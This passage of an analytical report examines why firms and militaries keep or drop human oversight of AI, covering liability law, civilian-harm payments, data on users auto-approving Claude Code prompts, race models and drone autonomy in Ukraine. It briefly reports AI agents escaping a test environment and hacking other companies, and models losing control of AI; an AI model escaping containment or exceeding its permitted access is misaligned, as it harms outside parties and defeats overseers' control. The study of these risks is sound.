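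Victims must also trace the harm to the system. A car crash leaves a wreck and a data log as evidence. But if a coding agent introduces a security hole into a shop's software, and thieves use it two years later to steal customers' card numbers, those customers will probably never learn that nobody reviewed the agent's change. When enough errors are this hard to trace, L can be close to zero even where the law is strict.

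### Governments and their contractors

In the US, the law sets L close to zero for much of what the armed forces do. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but its combatant activities exception bars claims that arise from combat in wartime. Another exception protects discretionary decisions, such as the choice of a helicopter design. American troops also cannot sue the government for injuries they suffer on duty, although they may be able to sue a contractor (Wright, 2026, *When You Are Injured on Active Duty*).

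Contractors have their own defence, which the Supreme Court established in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a training crash, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract, however, required a hatch that opened outward. The Court held that a supplier is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers involved.

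The test offers little help to a company that sells the military a standard product. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) notes that *Boyle* generally gives no immunity for a "stock model", or where the specifications do not mention the feature that caused the harm. The maker of an ordinary coding assistant would therefore still be exposed to liability if it sold the same assistant to a defence ministry. The defence is strongest where the government itself has decided to remove human oversight. For example, a supplier would probably be immune if the Pentagon specified in detail a drone that attacks without its operator's approval and the supplier warned of the risks.

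Lower courts had also used the combatant activities exception to protect contractors, until the Supreme Court stopped them in April 2026. The case concerned Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016 he built a bomb with tools from the base and set it off, killing five people and wounding 17. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor, which should have escorted Nayeb around the base but left him unwatched for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted Nayeb and suffered a fractured skull, sued the company. A lower court blocked the suit because the attack took place in a war zone.

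The Supreme Court revived the case by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the exception protects the government's own decisions about combat, and that it covers a contractor only if the contractor's conduct amounts to the military's own. Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions. The Court sent the case back for further proceedings, so Fluor has not yet had to pay damages.

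The case didn't involve AI, but it was about a failure to supervise. An AI contractor that broke a promise to keep a person watching its system would be in much the same position as Fluor, unlike one that built an unsupervised system because the military ordered it to. The ruling therefore gives contractors a reason to keep whatever oversight their contracts require, without giving the Pentagon a reason to require any.

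Some of the cost may still reach the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expects contractors to rethink their prices. If they charge more for systems with weak oversight, the Pentagon pays for the risk in advance, as with an insurance premium. Congress could also undo the ruling. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists a new law protecting contractors as one option, and notes that Congress has already given such protection to those who carry out atomic weapons testing.

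Secrecy also makes it harder to sue. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and a court may dismiss a case that can't go on without it. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the dissent in Hencely's case, worried that Fluor would demand sensitive documents and question commanders in order to blame the military. The law firm Duane Morris warns that this could lead to disputes over state secrets. Ordinary confidentiality can also defeat a claim. WJLTA's *Has the law of products liability kept up* (2025) describes plaintiffs who know too little about the equipment that injured them to work out what failed or which company to sue, whereas Hencely had an Army report that named Fluor.

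### Civilians near the target

Foreign civilians harmed in war usually have no legal claim. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) explains that international law lets courts punish people who deliberately attack civilians and requires states to make reparations for unlawful acts. But nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm, even when it kills many people.

The US sometimes pays victims voluntarily. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), states that the law does not require these payments and that they are not meant as compensation. The report covers 2025 and attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in Yemen. In all three cases, officials decided that payment was not appropriate.

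When the US does pay, the sums are small. The Intercept (2020) reported on 71 payments in Afghanistan and Iraq that ranged from $169 to $35,000. Even the largest falls short of the $40,000 needed to justify the $2 reviewer in the example. The Pentagon made only one payment in 2021 and none in 2022, according to The Nation (2024). A lack of money is hardly the obstacle, since Just Security calculated that the $3 million available for these payments is 0.00035% of the projected defence budget for 2025. If the Pentagon had divided all of it among the families of the 153 people killed in Yemen, it would have paid less than $20,000 per death.

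None of these figures is specific to AI, but the same payment rules would apply if software had picked the targets. The official count may be too low. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) cites the Yemen Data Project, which recorded at least 238 civilian deaths in the same campaign. The article also reports that the team handling civilian harm at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has shrunk from ten people to one.

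Civilian deaths can still hurt the military that causes them. The Pentagon's report acknowledges that protecting civilians helps keep the support of partner governments and makes operations more legitimate. A commander who alienates an ally may lose a base or vital intelligence. Such losses belong in L, but they tend to come late and to result from many strikes together, so an officer deciding whether one more analyst should check tonight's target list will have trouble estimating them.

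Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, wants to make states pay for "war torts", an idea she first proposed with autonomous weapons in mind. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines such a weapon sinking a cruise ship, destroying a village or shooting down a passenger jet when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In such a case, there is nobody to punish under criminal law. Domestic law deals with similar gaps through torts, wrongs for which the victim can claim money whether or not a crime took place.

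By 2022 Crootof had extended the proposal to all weapons and to lawful as well as unlawful acts. Her *Implementing War Torts* (2023) covers practical details such as what kinds of harm would count, how victims would prove causation, and what defences a state could raise. The formula shows the likely effect on oversight. If a state owed $1 million for every civilian it killed by mistake, and each error killed one person, it would be worth paying up to $50 for a review that is now worth almost nothing to the state.

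States would have to agree to liability for war torts, which is difficult because those that use force most would pay most. A state that owed money for each death would also have a new reason to dispute the count, and the Pentagon's count for Yemen already differs from that of outside monitors by 85 deaths. War torts would work best where independent investigators can reach the site. The Pentagon's assessors did not visit any of the three sites in Yemen.

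### Taxpayers, allies and soldiers

Sullivan points out that taxpayers pay for military errors too. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI developers, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, instead of choosing one. Sullivan thinks no business would accept losses on this scale, though a firm might run a small trial of several products. A more expensive example is the Army's 2018 contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for headsets that overlay information on a soldier's view. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that Microsoft never delivered an effective prototype and that the Army moved the contract to the weapons company Anduril.

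Wasted money and lost oversight are different problems, though. Running four models at once might even help the Pentagon notice when one is wrong. The examples show that the Pentagon can survive expensive mistakes, so it is under less financial pressure to be careful than a firm is.

Sullivan's example from Gaza is more relevant to oversight. With AI tools that suggest targets, the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year there to 100 a day. The law of war requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike separately, and sets no limit on the total harm. So 700 times as many targets can mean far more dead civilians without anyone breaking the law. In the formula, p could stay the same or even fall while the number of errors rises, and L would stay near zero for each error.

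He also describes "Test in Ukraine", a programme through which foreign arms companies test their weapons at the front. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, runs it. The companies get performance data from combat and quick advice from soldiers and engineers, and the head of Brave1 advertises that they needn't wait months for testing permits. If a weapon fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer, while the manufacturer abroad loses a prototype. Sullivan considers such a programme unthinkable in civilian life.

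The programme has a better justification than that comparison suggests, because Ukraine is fighting for survival and chose to take the risk in return for better weapons. Its front-line soldiers are also demanding customers who quickly reject weapons that don't work. Toh and Ayoub write that autonomous drones from American start-ups turned out to be error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam, and that Ukraine has made only limited use of them. But a buyer at war rejects a drone for missing its target, not for attacking without human approval, so this feedback improves reliability without protecting oversight.

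Losing its own troops is the one large harm that an armed force can't shift to others. Sullivan counts soldiers among the outsiders who bear the consequences of errors, but losing trained soldiers immediately weakens an army, whether or not their families can sue. The army has to recruit and train replacements, and it answers to voters and parents at home. The US government pays at least $100,000 to the family of a service member who dies on duty, which exceeds the break-even figure in the example and is nearly three times the largest of the payments in Afghanistan and Iraq. Commanders therefore have strong reasons to supervise any system that might hit their own side, besides the criminal and disciplinary penalties they could face.

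The risk of friendly fire gives militaries a reason to keep humans overseeing AI weapons only where their own troops are in danger. An unsupervised drone hunting for targets near friendly positions could kill friendly soldiers. The same drone sent deep behind enemy lines endangers mostly enemy soldiers and local civilians, and sending it instead of a crewed aircraft may save a pilot's life. Firms similarly distinguish between people who can hurt them and people who can't, but a bystander injured by a firm can usually at least sue.

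### What users do with approval prompts

Customers influence oversight by paying for it or switching it off. Coding agents offer unusually good evidence because their makers can count how often users do each. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when it asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had it approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

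Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by watching and intervening rather than approving each step. That is a fair reading of the averages, but 17% of interruptions were for slowness or excess, and interrupting a slow agent doesn't prevent harm.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported less reassuring figures. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Most requests are harmless, so a careful person would also approve most of them. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%)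 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These measured values of r are much worse than the 50% in the invented example. With the other numbers unchanged, they give the following break-even points.

| Who checks | Share of harmful actions caught | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the invented example | 50% | $40,000 |
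| Tester early in a session | 17% | about $118,000 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | about $147,000 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $400,000 |
| Average tester, counting only what the automated check misses | 0.6% | about $3.5 million |

The last row is based on the testers stopping just six commands that the automated check had let through. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, since clicking a button costs far less than $2. But to be worth the same wage as the invented reviewer, a tired reviewer needs ten times as much at stake, and a reviewer who sees only what a good automated check lets through needs almost ninety times as much.

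The experiment has limits. Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product. The testers worked on code that was not their own and had less to lose than an engineer whose database is at risk. They also had to answer a stream of prompts, so the result doesn't describe people who review a few important decisions. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar habits. It examined 290 reports about coding agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

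People scrutinize AI agents more closely when they see a reason to. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants' scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of a mistake, and they set firmer limits around sensitive data and destructive commands. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Users seem to value oversight of important decisions but resent oversight that constantly interrupts them.

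In August 2026 Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default for individuals and small teams. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt, and the system blocks risky ones or refers them to the user. At business customers that adopted the new mode, the people using it submitted about 25% more batches of code changes, though this may be because keener programmers started using it sooner. The company at first let large organisations decide whether to turn it on, so their administrators could review the change. It still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

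A program that approves another program's actions is not human oversight under the definition used here. Users with the automated check could still interrupt the program but no longer approved its actions beforehand, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this made them safer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, a firm can plausibly tell a court that it replaced a poor human check with a better automated one.

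### When customers want people back

Sometimes customers push companies to keep people involved. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the AI but began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

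Klarna's customers noticed bad service because they experienced it directly, and they could switch to a competitor. A programmer who loses a week's work to an AI agent's mistake can do the same. In such cases, lost sales penalize the company sooner than a lawsuit would and can partly substitute for one.

Customers put much less pressure on a company to correct errors that harm other people. A Tesla that was steering itself killed a woman standing at the roadside. She was not a customer, and Tesla's customers could still enjoy the feature, so only a court could make the company pay damages for her death. The families of civilians killed in drone strikes can rarely seek damages in court.

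Liability and customer demand can give a firm conflicting reasons to keep or remove approval prompts. Customers ask for fewer interruptions, and a rival will offer fewer if the firm does not. The firm's lawyers may want a prompt before every action, even if they know that hardly anyone reads the prompts, because a recorded approval shifts some of the blame to the user. A firm that follows their advice may lose customers without preventing many accidents.

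## Whether the contest repeats or can be lost once

A firm that loses customers because it keeps human reviewers for its AI can try to regain those customers next quarter, while an army that loses a decisive battle for the same reason may never fight another. Repetition matters because it lets rivals match each other's restraint and retaliate when one of them abandons it.

### How later rounds can protect oversight

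Suppose two rivals would each rather both keep human oversight than both drop it, but each would gain most by being the only one to drop it. They face this choice again in every round.

- R is what each gets in a round when both keep oversight.
- T is what a rival gets in a round when it alone drops oversight.
- P is what each gets in a round when both have dropped it.
- δ is the weight a rival gives to the next round compared with the present one, from 0 to 1. It combines how much the rival cares about the future with the chance that there will be another round.

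T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each rival keeps oversight as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. A rival that always keeps it gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that drops it gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping oversight is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so both can hold back if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. If dropping oversight first might win a war, T could be 20, and the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. Even that is too low if the victory is final, because the formula assumes that the loser survives to retaliate. If the winner gets at least R in every later round, no δ below 1 is high enough.

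Restraint also depends on rivals noticing when one of them drops oversight. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves a version of the condition in which they notice only with probability ψ. Rearranged, it is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + ψ(R − P)). If rivals notice one breach in four, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the ordinary contest and from 0.89 to 0.97 in the one that might win a war. Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two rivals who each expect the other to drop oversight can still both do so.

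Survival figures for American businesses give a rough idea of δ. If half of new establishments close within five years, about 87% survive each year on average. An owner who also discounts future profits by 10% a year has an annual δ of about 0.79, which is high enough for the ordinary contest but not for the one with T = 20. If rivals can respond within three months instead of a year, δ per round rises to about 0.94, which is high enough for both. So how quickly competitors notice and respond can matter as much as how long they expect to survive.

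States disappear far less often than businesses, so they are more likely to reach the next round. Based on survival alone, reciprocal restraint should be easier for states than for firms. But the large temptation payoff (T) in a war works against restraint, as does the difficulty of noticing that an enemy has changed a software setting so that its drones no longer wait for approval.

### Races with a single winner

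Some contests offer one large prize and no second round. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. The model covers safety precautions in general, which put a competitor at a disadvantage, and human oversight does the same when it slows a system down.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

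Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Every team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

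s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, which makes skill more important than risk-taking, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

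| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing where the teams stand adds danger here because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, while a team without that information can't tell whether a cut would help.

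The model gives no simple ranking of firms and armies by risk. Enemies at war have more enmity than companies, since a company that comes second can often stay in business. But a market usually has more competitors than a war. In the case without information, only the product of enmity (e) and the number of competitors (n) matters, so five firms with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two armies with an enmity of 1.

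The model also assumes that the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁)/(exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m measures how decisive the race is. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. With m = 6 the same lead gives it 65%, and with m = 50, 99%.

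More decisive races are generally more dangerous. When decisiveness (m) is close to zero, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so both states choose complete safety. When m is very high, the smallest advantage settles the race, so both have a strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding about information by showing that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. In their main worked example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it.

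The American and Soviet race to build long-range missiles partly fits the prediction that a state takes more risks when it thinks it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US built quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The prediction doesn't explain as well why the US went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead. Missile counts also don't measure how much safety either side gave up.

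Their account of the atomic bomb is closer to the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort was likely to gain little, and scientists still published important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the US spent heavily on the project. It went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere, which their own calculations had shown to be improbable. Racing for a technology can therefore become more dangerous as people understand it better, because they can see more clearly what a shortcut would gain them.

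How much a small advantage matters also varies within war and within markets. A few seconds may decide the outcome of a missile attack on a ship, but a slightly faster drone makes very little difference in a long war of attrition. Most firms with a slightly better product gain some customers but not the whole market.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Teams in these models choose their level of safety once, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), states decide repeatedly whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the state that is behind is fairly close, it uses the technology without catching up first.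 A military close behind a very hostile rival may therefore be the most likely to deploy weapons without human supervision.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two firms. Each chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and sees what the other does. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed. Once the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own AI's capability and fall with its rival's.

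Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and g is 0.5, so profits grow by only 10% a year if both slow to the pace of safety research. Slowing down removes the risk of disaster, so the firms are better off doing it together if racing carries a constant risk above about 10% a year. They may not manage to, however. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond safety and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

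Pacing is easier when firms are patient and safety research is faster, and harder when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it then builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they would pace more readily if they also had to pay for harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might extend to competition between the US and China. They would suit a long peacetime rivalry better than a war, in which an army that pauses may be overrun before the enemy pauses too.

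### The security dilemma

Paul Scharre argues that military competition can reduce human control even if no state wants it to. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he rejects the phrase "AI arms race" because arms races usually involve abnormal growth in military spending, above 10% a year on one definition. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research in 2020 at $5 billion, or about 0.7% of its budget. Spending has changed since then, but his main argument doesn't depend on these figures.

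He prefers the term "security dilemma", meaning that the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. If one army automates to react faster, its neighbours have less time to respond to an attack, so they automate too. All of them may end up with the same balance of power as before and less control over their weapons. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, asked what the US would do if competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad".

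Scharre sees the same dynamic in financial markets, where high-speed trading has contributed to sudden crashes. But markets have a regulator that can force every competitor to accept a limit, such as an automatic halt in trading when prices move too fast. States have no authority above them, so they would have to arrange such limits themselves. In the repeated game, a regulator that fines a firm 3 for dropping oversight lowers T from 5 to 2. That is less than R, so the firm does better by keeping oversight even if there is never another round.

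A regulator can protect companies from pressure by their rivals. This is probably the clearest structural difference between markets and battlefields, although a company that writes software for an unregulated purpose has no more protection than an army has. States can sometimes make restraint worthwhile without a regulator. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many countries gave up building nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. But inspectors can look for a reactor or an enrichment plant more easily than for a change in who approves a drone's target.

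*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the dilemma with a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. A state that pauses while its opponent gains 10 units of capability loses 10ψ of security immediately, while the danger from poorly controlled AI comes later. That difference in timing gives leaders a real reason to take the risk. But the formula has no term for harm from a state's own AI, so it can't show how leaders would weigh that harm against defeat.

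### Feedback in war and in peace

Repetition can mean two things. An organisation can use the same kind of system many times and learn from its failures. It can also face the same rival many times, and each side can show restraint in return for the other's. This is one reason it is too simple to say that markets repeat but wars don't.

An army has many chances to learn during a long war, as the testing programme in Ukraine shows. A manufacturer that revises a drone every three weeks produces 17 versions in a year. Losing one drone doesn't decide the war, so an army can try a model without an operator and return to the supervised one if the results are worse.

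The same war offers little chance for mutual restraint. Each side wants the other to lose, so an arrangement that spares both is worth much less to them than to two firms that can both prosper. Dasdan points out that Russia and Ukraine rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons. This is evidence about the number of drones, not about who controls them, but it shows that years of repetition can do little to produce restraint between enemies. Scharre recounts that Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French research. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

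In peacetime, by contrast, governments that expect to deal with each other for decades can trade concessions, but their armed forces learn little about how a system would perform against a real enemy. A crew may practise with an automated missile defence for years before it faces an attack, and the first attack may be the only one. Parnas raised this objection to the Strategic Defense Initiative. The contest such a system is built for may happen only once, even if the rivalry around it has lasted for generations.

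The speed of feedback varies as much in the market. An online shop learns within hours that its chatbot annoys customers, while a bank may need years to discover that its lending software misjudged a recession. A start-up with six months of cash left can lose permanently, and it has little reason to protect its long-term reputation when it may soon close.

### The race between AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI may be the most likely to see the outcome of their competition as final. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, examines these companies' incentives. It argues that drug companies also benefit from reaching the market early, but that pressure from customers, courts and regulators keeps them from racing to the bottom on safety.

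Askell and colleagues expected the pressure on companies to make their products safe to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, regulators know less than the developers, and much of the harm may fall on other people. Each company may then spend less on safety because it expects the others to do the same. Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies avoid these cuts: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if they do, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats.

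Trust alone isn't enough to make companies keep oversight. In a single round of the game described above, a company does better by dropping oversight, whatever it expects its rival to do. Either liability, regulation or something else has to change the payoffs, or the companies have to expect further rounds. Askell and colleagues considered further rounds likely, since developers may compete indefinitely to stay ahead rather than to reach a finishing line. They also doubted that being first is always an advantage. But in a footnote they warned that very fast progress could make the competition "more like a one-shot game", with less reason to cooperate.

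Many developers now describe their situation in similar terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the statement as saying each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress if necessary.

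Companies have still slowed down on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Pausing after a frightening incident is easier than lasting restraint, but OpenAI's pause shows that at least one leading company didn't think a short delay would make it lose the race.

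These examples concern how fast companies develop AI, but most firms that use AI don't compete to develop it. A bank can wait a year to buy a new model and stay in business. It still depends on the developers' decisions, which determine what the models can do and how much checking they need.

Oversight inside AI developers can also weaken without anyone abolishing it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, press reports and academic work. All four kept visible principles and review procedures, but Frimpong finds that their ethics staff often had only an advisory role and that faster product cycles left them less time to object. Google dismissed the prominent ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and prominent safety researchers left OpenAI. Evidence of conflict at Microsoft was harder to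 find.

The study can't show that competition caused these changes. Frimpong chose companies that already had documented controversies and faced strong competition, so he had no companies with less of either to compare them with. He also coded the documents alone and interviewed nobody. But the pattern is a plausible example of adaptation in the Price equation's sense, since none of the four companies had to fail for its reviewers to lose influence.

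### When losing control could lose the war

Commanders who drop oversight to win may lose as a result. A weapon that nobody can stop might fire on its own side or draw another country into the fighting. Scharre writes that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment, and often accept more weight or less convenience than a commercial buyer would to get it. But they also accept accidents as part of the job. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and the Pentagon kept developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft after four crashes killed 30 people.

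In the repeated game, the danger of losing control has to be large before it does much to protect oversight. Suppose an unsupervised weapon has a payoff of 20 if it works and −20 if it gets out of control. With a 10% chance of failure, the figure in Hendrycks's example, T falls only from 20 to 16, and the threshold for δ from 0.89 to 0.87. The chance of failure has to reach 37.5% before the threshold returns to 0.5. If the payoff from failure were −200, as it might be in a nuclear war, a chance of about 8% would be enough to make dropping oversight a poor choice even in a single round. This could help explain why the US promises to keep people in control of nuclear decisions while it automates the defence of ships.

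*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In its two-player model, the harm to a country from losing control can outweigh the benefit of winning, and self-interest can then favour a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe would hit a company just as hard when a rival causes it, waiting does not protect the company. It may therefore race even when it expects to lose on average, because racing gives it some chance of being the one in control.

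The disagreement depends on whether a rival would respond to a pause and on who is harmed when a system fails. An army that holds back a weapon liable to shoot its own soldiers protects them whatever the enemy does, but holding back an AI that might endanger everyone makes a country safer only if its rivals do the same.

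## Who can see and test the system: secrecy and adversaries

Rivals can reward each other's restraint only if they notice it, and courts, customers and voters can punish carelessness only if they hear about failures. Testers find some of an AI system's failures before it is used, though outsiders may not learn the results, and opponents expose others by attacking the system in use. Armies face far more determined opponents than most firms do. In Ukraine, each side's efforts to defeat the other's systems have given both a reason to automate the end of an attack and a reason to let a person choose the target.

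### Jamming and the operator's link

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. A camera on the drone sends video by radio to a pilot, who steers the drone into the target. The enemy transmits noise on the same frequencies to break the radio link, and hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends. In its 2026 analysis of autonomy, CSIS calls this link the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. When it breaks, most of them crash or drift off course.

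Russia attacks human control of drones both by cutting the signal and by killing the pilots who send it. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that Russia and its elite drone centre, Rubicon, have made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. Pilots are also scarce, and CSIS counts three to six people involved in a typical strike by a single FPV drone.

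One answer is terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone close to a target and marks it on the screen, and software then follows the image and steers the rest of the way, with or without a signal. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* describes a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, or 14 to 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

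In March 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* put the success rate of ordinary drones at around 10 to 20% and that of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70 to 80%, which would let Ukrainian forces destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The figures are roughly consistent, since a 15% success rate means almost seven drones per hit on average and a 75% rate means 1.3. But they come from a study based on interviews with officers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. According to Litnarovych, a reporter for UNITED24 Media, The Fourth Law's chief executive made a smaller claim in September 2025, that his own product made strikes two to four times as effective.

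Few drones had such equipment at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In September 2025 the makers of the Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used FPV drones, announced that terminal guidance would be standard. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and that longer-range ones followed in 2026. The LITAVR, a drone that hunts other drones, has included terminal guidance at no extra cost since March 2026, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*. These reports aren't enough to calculate a percentage for 2026, but they show that terminal guidance has gone from a special purchase to standard equipment on some major models.

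Jamming has also produced a rival solution that keeps the pilot in control. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that such drones had grown from about a fifth of those used by Ukraine's National Guard to 70%. In April, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) described a similar surge across the armed forces. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gives lower shares for the two armies in April, 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones.

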